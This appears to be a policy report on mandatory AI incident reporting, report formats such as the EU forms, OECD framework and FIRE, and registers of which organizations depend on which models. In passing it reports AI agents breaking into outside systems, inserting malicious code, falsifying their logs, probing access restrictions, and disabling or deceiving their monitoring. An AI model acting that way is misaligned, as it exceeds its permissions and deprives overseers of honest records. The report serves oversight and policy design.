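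Near misses are also easier to investigate in some ways. Nobody is grieving or suing, the systems are usually intact, and the company has less reason to hide its mistakes. Hoefer writes that near misses can show what nearly fails repeatedly, while an accident shows what failed once. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examined nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, includes near misses in its definition of an incident. GovAI mentions agents that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. If a reviewer catches such code, it does no harm, but the same agent may try again where nobody is checking.

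Wider triggers would also have to cover more companies. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that thresholds based on computing power cannot account for agents. Matias and Zhang would judge risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has. They also want reports from the whole supply chain, because the developer of an open-weight model often cannot see what happens to the model after release. In June, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated that openly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If such a worm got loose, a rule that covered only the developers of the largest models would not require anyone to report it.

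### The case against

Companies already run so many agents that a broad rule could produce more reports than anyone can read. If agents perform 10 million tasks a day and one in 100,000 involves a control incident, companies would file 100 reports a day, or 36,500 a year. The EU AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the office gained its enforcement powers in August (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If the entire unit did nothing else, each person would have to read four or five reports every working day. If 20 of the year's reports were alarming, the unit would have to read about 1,800 reports to find each one.

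In finance, nobody examined the European reports on Archegos in time, and the same could happen with AI incident reports. Software can sort them, and a language model could probably do much of the first reading, but someone still has to decide what to look for and act on what is found.

A near miss is also hard to define. If an agent tries 50 times to get past an access restriction, that may count as 50 near misses, one, or none if it was never likely to succeed. Cautious companies would report everything to protect themselves, and others would report very little. An authority might then conclude from the number of reports that the most careful developer is the most dangerous.

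Developers deliberately give models chances to misbehave in tests. Reporting every failure in these tests would reveal little about real risk and could discourage developers from testing. A candid account of what engineers knew could also help someone who sues the company.

These objections seem to me to show that near misses should not all be reported individually and quickly.

### GovAI's recommendations

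GovAI published seven recommendations in September. The incidents of 2026 provide at least some support for each of them:

| Recommendation | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Agents tried to add malicious code to an open-source project |
| Cover training, testing and use inside the company | The Hugging Face agents were taking a test, and one model was unreleased |
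| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI allowed outside investigators in, but the inquiry was voluntary and limited |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Hugging Face could not identify the model that attacked it |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Some agents had falsified their logs |
| Test legal protections for early, candid reports | OpenAI finished its own investigation before telling Australia |
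| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all broke into outside systems |

The second recommendation would probably achieve the most for the least effort. Each law would need only one more sentence, stating that an incident during a test counts like any other. That sentence would have settled much of the argument over the Hugging Face case in Europe. It would not be enough in California, because SB 53 would still cover only incidents that involve an injury, a catastrophe or a dangerous deception.

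The third, investigation, takes more resources because it can occupy experts for weeks, and few people are both qualified and independent of the developers. GovAI would reserve it for sufficiently serious events, so someone has to sort the reports first. The seventh, sharing lessons across the industry, matters most for systemic risk. When one developer fixes a weakness in its own test environment, other developers may still have the same weakness. GovAI notes that the EU does not currently require developers to share these lessons.

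### Different deadlines for different events

Most of the disagreement over wider triggers disappears if the deadline and the amount of detail depend on the event. The idea is not new. In 2024 CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, proposed combining mandatory reports of certain incidents with voluntary reports of others. A version based on the events of 2026 could look like this:

| Event | Deadline after detection | What the company sends |
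|---|---|---|
| People are in danger, critical infrastructure is failing, or an agent is still out of control | 24 hours | A phone call or short notice, with details later |
| An agent has affected an outside system or person without permission, or has disabled or deceived its monitoring | 72 hours | An individual report, and a notice to anyone affected |
| Other control incidents, near misses, and repeated errors by a model in use | Every three months | Numbers of each type, with short accounts of the most informative cases |
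| Anything else | None | A voluntary report, which anyone may file |

The 72-hour category would cover the incidents involving the Medicare portal, the visa forms, the Philadelphia tip and the German wiki, as well as the break-ins by Claude and Gemini, whether or not they did measurable harm. OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack within 24 hours if it had detected the attack while the agents were still active. A company can usually tell within a day whether its agent touched someone else's system, which is much easier than estimating whether an event materially increased a catastrophic risk.

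This would also keep the number of reports manageable. If one in 100 of the 36,500 control incidents reached an outside party, the authority would receive 365 individual reports a year, or one a day. Quarterly summaries from 20 developers would add another 80. The summaries would omit some detail, so companies should keep the underlying records in case the authority asks for them.

Errors like the misread comma belong in the quarterly category. Software vendors and large deployers would have to file quarterly reports too, since the developer may never hear of these errors. Three months is slow for an error that could kill a patient, but the hospital in the example had already reported its near miss to the health regulator. It would only have needed to add the model's code to that report.

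Companies would still decide which category an event belongs in, and some would choose the one with the later deadline whenever they could. An authority could check by reading a random sample of the records behind each quarterly summary. If it read 200 records and found four that belonged in the 72-hour category, it could estimate that about 2% of the events behind that summary were misclassified, and ask the company to find and report the rest.

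## What an incident report contains and how reports are made comparable

Once companies have to report incidents, an authority will want to know whether incidents are becoming more common, which models they involve and what causes them. How easily it can find out depends on the report form. A computer can count entries in fixed-format fields, such as dates and tick boxes. Someone has to read and sort free text before a computer can count it, but free text can describe things the form's designers did not foresee.

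### The EU form for high-risk systems

The European Commission has written a separate form for each of the AI Act's two reporting duties. Vendors of high-risk systems would use the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)*, which has five sections:

| Section | Codes, dates, numbers and tick boxes | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Administration | Authority's reference number; dates of the incident, its detection and the report; type of report; type of harm; sender's role | Names and addresses; other authorities already informed |
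| AI system | EU database number; serial, lot and version numbers | Name, description and purpose |
| Incident | Estimated number of users affected; whether a professional was operating the system | What went wrong, the effects and the likely cause; remedial actions |
| Vendor's analysis | Whether the vendor has reviewed its risk assessment, and whether the assessment is still adequate | Early findings, further investigations, root causes |
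| Comments | None | Anything else |

The form has eight boxes for the type of harm, from death to "all other reportable incidents", but no scale for severity, so a vendor would tick the same box for one death as for fifty. Causes are recorded only as free text, so an authority would have to read every report to count the incidents that followed a model update.

The section on the AI system seems to come from a form for physical products, perhaps medical devices, since it has spaces for a lot number and firmware version. Its "Model" field is next to the catalogue number. The vendor of NoteWard, the hospital product in the comma example, would probably enter something like "NoteWard Pro" there rather than M-0417.

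The form is better at connecting successive reports of the same incident. The authority gives the incident a reference number, and the vendor marks each report as initial, follow-up, final, or initial and final combined. In a final report, the vendor can conclude that the incident was not reportable after all, so the authority knows to remove it from the count. But the number comes from one national authority, so an incident that harmed patients in France and Spain could have a different number in each country. The form has space to name other authorities that already know about the incident, but no separate field for their reference numbers.

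### The EU form for models with systemic risk

The Commission published the second form on November 4, 2025. Its fields follow the code of practice for general-purpose models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The part of the code that covers incidents, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires seven items in the initial report:

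- the start and end dates
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the available evidence of the model's involvement
- the developer's response
- anything the developer recommends that authorities do

The final report must add an analysis of the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. It must also describe related patterns the developer has noticed, such as data on near misses. If the developer doesn't know something yet, it must say so.

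An investigator would learn more from these items than from the high-risk form, but they are harder to count. Only the dates and the model are well suited to fixed codes. The code of practice says that one model can have many versions, with different tools and safeguards, but not how to identify them. Its list of items also lacks an incident number. act legal says that one would expect a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which implies that the form has none.

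With an update every four weeks, an incident that took six months to resolve could produce eight reports. Developers may also add similar incidents to their report on the first one, so the number of reports can be higher or lower than the number of incidents. The AI Office can match reports to incidents by hand while few companies report. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the rules would cover 5 to 15 developers, but they also cited estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the compute threshold within a few years.

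### The OECD framework and the public databases

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, has designed a common list of questions for all countries. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's role, information about the sender, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The date, the country, the system's name and the organization behind it are optional. This makes it easy for a bystander to file a report, but a valid report could lack the details an authority needs to recognize a duplicate. The framework has no incident number either.

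Its categories of harm resemble the EU's but do not convert cleanly:

| EU high-risk form | OECD framework |
|---|---|
| Death; harm to health | Physical; psychological |
| Disruption of the management of critical infrastructure; disruption of its operation | Public interest or critical infrastructure |
| Breach of fundamental rights | Human or fundamental rights |
| Harm to property | Economic or property |
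| Harm to the environment | Environmental |
| No equivalent | Reputational |

An official converting reports between the OECD and EU categories would often have to read the incident description. "Physical" harm in an OECD report could be a death or a broken wrist, and the EU's "harm to health" could be physical or psychological.

Adoption has been limited so far. In its draft guidance on high-risk systems, the European Commission seeks to follow the OECD framework "wherever possible", and the OECD encourages national authorities to test the framework. The OECD also plans to use it for public submissions to its own AI Incidents Monitor, which finds incidents in the news.

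Perset and colleagues chose the 29 criteria by comparing four sources: the AI Incidents Monitor, the AI Incident Database (whose editors review each case), an international portal for product recalls, and a scheme for classifying AI systems. They found 88 criteria, of which only 10 appeared in at least three sources. This low overlap somewhat overstates how much incident collections disagree, because only two of the four sources are collections of AI incidents. Those two still differ a lot. The AI Incident Database classifies cases under two separate schemes, with 70 and 18 criteria, while the Monitor has 27. A researcher combining them would have to convert the categories and remove duplicate cases, and the result would still depend on what journalists and volunteers had noticed.

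### Reporting once to several authorities

Finance has a more exact format, the FSB's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025), which covers operational incidents at financial firms, such as outages and cyberattacks. It defines 87 items, 39 of which authorities may leave out, and lets each authority set its own reporting triggers and deadlines.

Each report lists its recipients, so a firm can send the same file to several authorities. Suppose a bank reports an outage to authority A on Monday. On Tuesday the outage also meets authority B's reporting threshold, so the bank sends B an initial report that names A as an earlier recipient. The bank sends its next update to both. If A forwards that update to authority C, C can see from the file that A passed it on. A firm can send one file to several authorities only if they want the same kind of report at the same time, because one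 file cannot be an initial report for B and a final report for A.

FIRE is voluntary, and the United Kingdom is the clearest case of adoption. The Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA's) *PS26/2* (2026) creates a single reporting regime for the country's three main financial authorities from March 18, 2027. The regime aligns with FIRE, according to Forvis Mazars' *FCA new rules for reporting operational incidents and third parties*. Banks that answer to both the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority can send them a joint report, according to TLT's *New operational incident reporting rules for banks and CRR firms*.

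The British authorities share a form without having to agree on why an incident matters. The FCA explains that firms choose their reason for reporting from one list, which includes consumer harm for the FCA, policyholder protection for the PRA, and financial stability for the PRA and the Bank of England. AI, health and water regulators could share a form in the same way.

But reporting could take more work if only some countries adopt FIRE. GFMA (2024), which represents large financial firms, warned that its members would have to build extra processes for those countries while keeping the old ones for the rest.

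The EU has had a single channel for product security reports since September 11, 2026. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, explains that one notification from a manufacturer reaches ENISA and the cybersecurity teams of every member state where the product is available.

### One event, eight messages

Suppose that the water utility's Tidestock agent, without instruction, logs into a chemical supplier's system and cancels other customers' orders. The developer of the model, the utility and the supplier all report it:

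| Sender | Recipient | Sender's own number | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | AI authority | INC-88 | Initial, update, final |
| Utility | AI authority | 2026-014 | Initial, final |
| Utility | Cybersecurity agency | 2026-014 | Initial, final |
| Supplier | Cybersecurity agency | T-5521 | Initial |

The number of incidents depends on what the authorities can match:

| Method | AI authority | Cybersecurity agency | Both together |
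|---|---|---|---|
| Count every message | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Link each sender's updates | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Also match the senders' own numbers across authorities | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Use a shared incident number | 1 | 1 | 1 |

FIRE supports nothing beyond the third method because the reporting firm supplies the incident number, and even that number is optional. A supervisor can use these reports to count the firms that had trouble, but not the separate events that caused it. An event that many firms diligently report also looks worse than one that a single firm reports.

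A shared number is harder to arrange because the three companies may not know about one another at first. The first authority to receive a report could issue the number, and the company that sent it could pass the number on to anyone it notifies. If the supplier reported before it heard from the utility, the authorities would have to look for reports with the same system code, overlapping dates and the same affected organizations, and have a person confirm each match.

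When officials merge reports that appear to describe the same incident, they should keep every original and be able to undo the merge, since mistakenly combining two incidents could hide a second victim. They should also keep any contradictions between the reports. If the developer reports 40 canceled orders and the supplier reports 55, somebody needs to find out why, as when two reports of the same derivatives trade do not match.

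The comma errors at the hospital, the lender and the utility happened at different times, so it makes sense to count them as three incidents. But they have one cause, and an authority also needs to count causes. It could give each incident its own number and add a shared fault number once the developer had found the error. Cybersecurity already uses CVE codes this way, with one code for each software flaw no matter how many companies are attacked through it.

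### Severity, causes and names

FIRE grades severity in six steps from "nil" to "extreme", according to how the firm responds. An incident becomes "medium" when the firm starts its crisis procedures and "high" when its most senior crisis leaders take over. A firm can judge this on the first day, but the grade depends partly on how the firm is organized. In a company of ten people, the chief executive may handle a problem that a large bank would leave to its technology department.

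The OECD's severity scale runs from "hazard" to "disaster" according to the harm, but the person submitting a report can select more than one level. A safer system would have companies report facts, such as the number of deaths, the systems an agent entered and the hours of disruption, and have the authority calculate the severity. If the authority later changed the scale, it could recalculate the old scores.

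Causes and events need separate lists. As the FSB points out, many existing lists mix the two, for example by offering both "phishing" and "data breach" when a phishing email can cause a data breach. If one authority files such a case under phishing and another under data breaches, their figures are not comparable. FIRE therefore has five incident types and a separate list of 27 causes in six families.

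Even with a good list, people may classify the same event differently. In the comma example, one analyst might attribute the mortgage lender's wrongful refusals to poor testing, another to a badly controlled software change, and a third to a failure at a supplier. FIRE's list includes all three causes, and a firm can enter several and mark each as a root or contributory cause, but analysts may still disagree about which is which. An authority can measure this disagreement by having two people classify a sample of reports independently. If they agree on only 60 out of 100, a rise in one category from 20 reports to 25 may reflect inconsistent classification rather than a real increase.

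Names also need fixed codes, or a computer will count "Lendwright" and "LendWright 4" as two products. FIRE uses standard codes for countries, currencies and dates, and accepts LEIs. It has no field for an AI model, but the field for whoever or whatever caused the incident accepts any type of identifier, so the lender could enter M-0417 there.

### Why a count needs a denominator

Suppose an authority removes duplicates and counts 100 incident reports in one year and 200 in the next. The table shows three possible explanations for the increase. An agent-hour is one agent running for one hour.

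| | First year | More use | Better detection | More harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Million agent-hours | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Share of incidents that companies detect | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Actual incidents | 200 | 400 | 200 | 400 |
| Reports per million agent-hours | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Actual incidents per million agent-hours | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The authority sees only the number of reports unless companies also report how many hours their agents ran. With that figure, it can identify the case of more use, because the rate stays at 2. It still cannot distinguish better detection from more harm, because the rate is 4 in both cases.

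To separate these two cases, the authority needs to estimate what share of incidents companies miss. It could have testers stage harmless incidents without warning the monitoring staff. If the staff noticed 25 out of 50, the detection rate would be about 50%, with a plausible range of 36% to 64%. Four reports per million agent-hours would then mean about 8 actual incidents, with a range of 6 to 11. The true number could be higher still, because real incidents may be harder to notice than staged ones.

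Agent-hours are an imperfect measure because a faster model does more in an hour, and an agent that can spend money has more opportunity to do harm than one that summarizes documents. Companies could report hours separately for agents with and without access to outside systems. The total number of incidents matters as well as the rate, because if use doubles and the rate stays the same, society has to deal with twice as many incidents.

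### Automatic checks and new kinds of failure

A machine-readable format lets software reject some errors before a report reaches an official. Under FIRE's rules, a firm cannot have detected an incident before it occurred, a final report cannot describe an incident that is still open, and at least one of the causes in a report must be a root cause. These checks would not catch a company that reported 3 compromised systems when there were 300. The FSB's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE) taxonomy package* (2025) notes that an Excel add-in could run the checks and produce the finished file, so a small company would not need a new reporting system. The package uses XBRL, a common language for business reports, but BIS's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* describes this only as an example.

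Fixed categories like FIRE's can also hide a new kind of failure. None of the 27 causes in FIRE, which dates from April 2025, describes an AI agent that acts without instruction. A bank whose agent broke into a supplier's network might have to choose "unspecified information system failure", and in the statistics the break-in would look much like a server crash. The bank's supervisor could not add a field for such cases and remain fully aligned with FIRE, because the format does not allow local additions.

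Free-text descriptions partly solve this problem. FIRE requires one at every reporting stage, so the bank's account of the break-in would remain on record even if its category was useless. If an authority later added a category for control incidents, it could have a language model search the old descriptions, have officials check a sample of the results, and then estimate how common such incidents were before the category existed.

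Categories also need regular revision. The FSB plans a workshop in 2027 to decide whether FIRE needs changes. Every FIRE report includes the version it follows, so an authority can tell old categories from new ones. Because AI can change a lot in two years, an authority could also review its list whenever more than, say, 10% of a quarter's reports fall under "other" or "unspecified".

Reclassification works only if the sender recorded the detail that later turned out to matter. If the mortgage lender's first report said only that the software had refused applicants with adequate incomes, regulators could not discover the misread comma by reclassifying the report.

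## Reporting which organizations depend on which models

Incident reports reach an authority after something has failed, and a developer's registry entry describes a model without listing its users. An authority with both might still not know that a thousand organizations rely on the same model. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at airlines, hospitals and banks. Each customer had picked a well-regarded supplier and had little reason to ask how many others used it too.

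A shared AI model is often harder to spot than a shared security program, because many organizations buy the model inside another company's product. In dependency reports, deployers state which AI models and suppliers their important functions rely on. These reports would let an authority see that many organizations depend on the same model or supplier before that dependence causes harm.

### Why more users do not dilute a shared fault

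A bank with 10,000 small loans can predict its losses fairly well, because most defaults have unrelated causes. Nagaraj and Lee prove that this kind of averaging fails for AI agents that share a model.

Their simplest theorem divides each agent's losses into two parts. One part comes from the agent's own faults, which are unrelated to anyone else's. The other comes from a fault in the shared model, which strikes every agent at once. The theorem concerns the average loss per agent in the worst cases, such as the worst 5% of years. As the number of agents grows, this average approaches:

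M × p / 0.05 + m

Here M is the loss per agent when the shared model fails, p is the chance of that in a given year (at most 5%), and m is the average loss from other causes. Suppose that M is €1 million, p is 1% and m is €20,000. The table compares this with a case in which each agent has its own 1% chance of losing €1 million, independently of the others:

| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
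|---|---|---|
| Average loss per agent, all years | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Average loss per agent, worst 5% of years | About €30,000 | €220,000 |

With a shared model, the worst five years in a century would typically include one year in which every agent loses €1,020,000 and four ordinary years with losses of €20,000. The average loss over those five years would be €220,000, regardless of the number of agents.

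A second theorem covers attacks that spread from one agent to another. If each compromised agent compromises 1.5 others on average, an outbreak can reach 58% of a large population. If half of the vulnerable agents instead run a different model that the attack doesn't work on, the average falls to 0.75 and the outbreak dies out.

The theorems support Nagaraj and Lee's case for limits on shared dependence, but don't show how strict the limits should be. Limits may push firms onto worse models. Suppose the best model has a 1% chance of a serious fault each year, two others have a 3% chance each, and the faults are independent. If a sector moves from using only the best model to an even split among all three, the expected share of firms hit by a fault each year rises from 1% to about 2.3%, but the chance that every firm is hit in the same year falls from 1% to about 1 in 110,000. That could be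 worthwhile for payment systems but not for software that drafts letters.

Dependency reports would also miss the danger of ordinary herding. The two economists show that agents running on entirely different models can still produce a common loss if they react to one another, and react more strongly under stress.

### Five suppliers, one model

The Herfindahl index, a common measure of concentration, is the sum of the suppliers' squared market shares. It equals 1 when there is a single supplier and is close to 0 when there are many small ones. Nagaraj and Lee include a version of it among the figures that could help predict losses.

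Suppose that five resellers each supply 20% of the banks in a country. The index is 5 × 0.2², or 0.20. If three of them run on the same model, the shares of the models are 60%, 20% and 20%, and the index is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44. If the developer of that model and one of the others also rent from the same cloud company, the market is more concentrated still:

| What the authority counts | Shares | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
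|---|---|---|---|
| Resellers | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0.20 | 5 |
| Models | 60, 20, 20 | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| Cloud companies | 80, 20 | 0.68 | 1.5 |

An authority that knew only the resellers would expect a fault to hit a fifth of the banks, when it could hit three-fifths.

Missing answers make the index much less informative. Suppose two of the five resellers refuse to name their models, and two of the other three use the same one. If the two that refuse each use a model that no other reseller uses, the index is 0.28. If both use the common model, it is 0.68. The authority could not tell a fairly diverse market from one in which a fault in one model would reach 80% of the banks.

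If the index counts every bank equally, a small savings bank has as much weight as one that clears payments for half the country. An authority should therefore calculate the index separately for each important function and weight each bank by how much of that function it performs.

### The registers that EU financial firms file

The closest working example is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law on technology risk in finance that has applied since January 2025. Banks, insurers and other financial firms must keep a register of their contracts for technology services, which supervisors collect every year. If the invented mortgage lender from the comma example were an EU bank, its entry for Lendwright would look roughly like this:

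| Subject | Entry |
|---|---|
| Firm | The lender's LEI |
| Contract | Reference number, dates, yearly cost |
| Function | Mortgage approvals, marked as critical or important |
| Type of service | Software as a service |
| Direct supplier, rank 1 | The vendor's LEI or EU company number |
| Subcontractor, rank 2 | The company whose services the vendor relies on |
| Replacement | How easily the lender could switch, whether it has an exit plan, and the effect of losing the service |

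The ranks let an authority follow the chain from a bank to its supplier and then to that supplier's suppliers. However, firms only have to list subcontractors whose failure could disrupt a service that supports a critical or important function.

The EU's banking, insurance and securities authorities (the European Supervisory Authorities) wanted every supplier to have an LEI. The European Commission insisted that suppliers based in the EU could use the number from their national company register instead. The same supplier can therefore appear under different codes in two banks' registers, and somebody has to match them.

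Data quality has been a problem from the start. In a voluntary trial in 2024, the authorities tested almost 1,000 registers with 116 automatic checks. Only 6.5% passed all of them, though half of the others failed fewer than five. With so many checks, even fairly good data can have a low pass rate, as with the matching of swap reports. Some errors, such as a missing cost figure, hardly matter, but a single wrong supplier code can break the chain.

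The first compulsory collection took place in 2025, and firms had to submit their registers for the second in March 2026. According to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Reporting Registers of Information*, the European Banking Authority announced in February that it would also review the content of the files because of quality problems, and that firms might have to resubmit in April. The authorities do not seem to have published a pass rate for either year, so it is unclear how much the registers have improved.

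Even so, the data were good enough for the authorities to designate 19 suppliers as critical in November 2025, which puts those suppliers under direct oversight. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the authorities started from the registers, then assessed each supplier's systemic importance, its role in critical functions and how easily firms could replace it. They gave the suppliers they judged critical a chance to object. The list includes cloud, data center and network companies, as well as suppliers of specialized financial technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025).

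No specialist AI developer is on the list. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, indicated that such companies were likely to meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, the joint oversight director for DORA, said that AI companies had expressed interest in joining, perhaps because banks would find a supervised supplier easier to approve. The officials gave no timetable, and PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) reports only that DORA could "eventually" reach them.

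If a developer were designated a critical supplier, its overseer could ask it which financial firms and resellers use each of its models. At present, the authorities would have to piece this together from thousands of registers.

### Why the registers do not show AI models

An official who searched the DORA registers for M-0417, the faulty model in the comma example, would find nothing, because the supplier codes identify companies, not models. The standard form lists 19 types of service, from software licenses to cloud platforms, but none for AI.

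If a bank uses a model that a cloud company runs on its own computers, the bank may list only the cloud company and not the model's developer. Business Quarter notes that financial firms must consider their dependence on model developers even when their contract is with another software supplier. A bank that does this carefully may still have no field in which to enter the model.

One could add a field, but a yearly entry would soon be wrong, because vendors change models more often than that. It would be better for deployers to report the code of the product and for the vendor to keep the link from product to model current in a registry. The dependency reports in the comma example might look like this:

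| Deployer | Function | Product | Fallback | Model, from the registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group | Prescriptions | NoteWard, S-1180 | Doctors write them by hand | M-0533, derived from M-0417 |
| Mortgage lender | Loan approvals | Lendwright, S-3105 | A second product, S-3342 | M-0417 |
| Water utility | Chemical orders | Tidestock, S-2290 | Staff order by phone | M-0417 |

The deployers would fill in the first four columns, and the registry would supply the last. The authority could warn all three deployers and also look up S-3342, the lender's fallback. If that product also runs on M-0417, the lender may not know that it has no real backup despite having two contracts.

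### What financial authorities say they are missing

The Financial Stability Board's 2025 report on monitoring AI found gaps in data and definitions. It suggests indicators for how critical an AI service is to a firm, how concentrated its supply is and how easily the firm could replace it. The DORA registers have fields for much of this, but those fields apply to the supplier's whole service rather than to the model. From March 2027, British financial firms will also have to report their important suppliers.

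In a Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey published in November 2024, the three most frequently named suppliers of models accounted for 44% of all mentions. That share is a weak measure of dependence, since a model behind a staff chatbot counts as much as one that blocks suspicious payments. Of the firms surveyed, 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, often because another company had developed it.

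EU financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, and nearly a third originated in failures at third parties, according to A&O Shearman's *ESAs 2025 report on major ICT-related incidents*. The European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) said the direct effect on clients and transactions was generally limited. If the authorities matched these roughly 1,100 incidents with the registers, they could see which other firms relied on the same suppliers. They could also look for suppliers with many dependent firms and no incidents so far, because a first failure there might do the most damage.

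A register of suppliers is designed mainly for outages, but a model can cause trouble while working normally. If many funds use one model to interpret the news, they may all sell at the same moment. Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok (2025) argue in *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* that DORA and the Financial Stability Board's guidance concentrate on operational resilience and neglect the risks of AI in algorithmic trading. They point to August 5, 2024, when Japanese and US shares plunged and an International Monetary Fund official suggested that AI-driven trading might have contributed. To test that suggestion, an authority would need to know which funds used which models and what they traded.

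Supervisors may depend on the same models as the firms they supervise. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, expect a few large vendors to dominate because AI requires scarce computing power, data and skilled staff. They warn that an authority that uses the same AI as the firms it supervises may notice the resulting weaknesses only after a crisis has begun. They recommend that authorities run alternative systems from several vendors, trained on different data. An authority should therefore complete its own dependency report and check that its alternative systems do not run on the same model.

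### A second dependency: who has financed the AI companies

An organization can also depend on an AI company by lending it money or buying its shares. In its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The Bank warned that this makes stress in one area more likely to spread. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026.

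Suppose a chip company invests $10 billion in a developer. The developer pays the money to a cloud company for computing power. The cloud company raises another $20 billion by issuing bonds and buys $30 billion of chips from the chip company. If the developer loses its customers, the chip company loses its investment and future sales. The cloud company loses income that it needs to repay the bonds, and the bondholders may be pension funds and insurers with no obvious connection to AI.

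The same bank can have both the financial and the technical dependencies. Its credit department may have lent to the cloud company, while its fraud department relies on the developer's model. If the developer goes bankrupt and switches off its service, the bank may lose its fraud checks and money on the loan in the same week. The two departments may not have known about each other's exposure.

Authorities in the euro area have some of the data needed to find such banks. The European Central Bank's AnaCredit database records individual bank loans to companies and can identify the borrowers by LEI. Staff could match those LEIs to the suppliers in the DORA registers. But they would miss loans from private credit funds, which do not report to AnaCredit. They could also miss loans to a data center that borrowed through a separate company whose LEI record names no parent. As with Archegos, each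 lender would know its own exposure but might have to guess the other lenders'.

### Who should do the reporting

Dependency reports would put the work on deployers, who far outnumber developers and usually know less about the models. If 20,000 financial firms each spent five hours a year tracing the models behind their products, the total would be 100,000 hours, or nearly 60 people working full time. Much of that work would be duplicated, because hundreds of customers would ask the same vendor the same question. If vendors recorded in a registry which models each product uses, and each firm needed only half an hour to copy the product codes, the total would fall to 10,000 hours.

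An authority could also use other sources:

| Source | What it shows best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from all deployers | Which organizations to warn, and which functions are at risk | Models that vendors do not disclose |
| A random sample of deployers | How common a model is | Most of the organizations to warn |
| A voluntary survey | Broad trends, at low cost | Firms that do not answer; models that firms cannot name |
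| Usage data from developers and cloud companies | The number and identity of direct customers | What customers use the model for; private copies of open models |

A random sample of 400 firms would be enough to estimate a model's share of users to within about five percentage points, but it could easily miss a clearing house that every bank relies on. The authority should therefore include all the most important firms and sample only the rest.

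Usage data cost even less to collect, since a few dozen companies could supply most of them. But usage is a poor guide to importance. A bank's customer chatbot may produce a thousand times as much text as the agent that approves large payments, even though a failure of the agent would be much more serious. Usage data would also be incomplete. A developer that sells through resellers may not know who the final customers are, and nobody receives usage data when a hospital runs an open model on its own machines.

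Regulators could sensibly collect customer lists, with LEIs, from developers and cloud companies every quarter, and require dependency reports only from organizations with critical functions. Those organizations would report once a year and whenever they moved an important function to a different product. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements would report nothing. The dependency reports would miss small deployers that matter collectively, such as thousands of medical practices using one product, but the vendor's customer list would reveal most of them.

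### Outside finance

No other sector seems to have anything as complete as the DORA registers. The nearest equivalents come from software security and describe products rather than the organizations that use them. Since 2023, makers of internet-connected medical devices have had to give the US Food and Drug Administration a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components. Common formats for these lists can now include AI models. A regulator can use the lists to find which devices contain a faulty component, but not which hospitals own those devices.

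From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of most products with digital elements to produce similar lists. It also lets national authorities request the lists to assess how far the EU as a whole depends on particular components. This assessment is close to the concentration test needed for AI, but a model that a product accesses over the internet may not count as a component.

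The rules are looser for the organizations themselves. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law for essential services, requires hospitals, water companies and power companies to manage the risks from their suppliers, but not to file a standard register of those suppliers. US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, in which they report whether each system was developed in-house or by a contractor. The inventories cover only the government's own systems.

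In the comma example, only the lender would have to file a supplier register, and only if it were an EU financial firm. The hospital and the water utility could rely on the same model for years without having to tell any authority.

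## Sharing reports between authorities and keeping them confidential

An authority could use a list of every hospital, lender and water utility that relies on a faulty model to warn them, but an attacker who obtained the list could use it to choose targets. Combining reports makes this problem worse, because facts that are harmless separately can be sensitive together. For example, a competitor could estimate the size and timing of a developer's next model from the developer's chip count, its cloud company's bills and a new number in the model registry.

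Joined reports can also contain personal data, unfixed security weaknesses, and admissions that would help a plaintiff. Critics of the Consolidated Audit Trail objected to the same codes that made the database useful. Confidentiality also affects what an authority learns, since a developer that expects its report to leak will include as little as the law allows.

### Who may pass on a report in California and New York

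Both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so a journalist cannot get one by requesting it. The exemptions also cover developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Officials may pass reports on to other parts of government, under different conditions:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Possible recipients | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies" | "Other governmental entities" |
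| Risks to trade secrets and security | Officials must "strongly consider" them before sharing | Officials may consider them |
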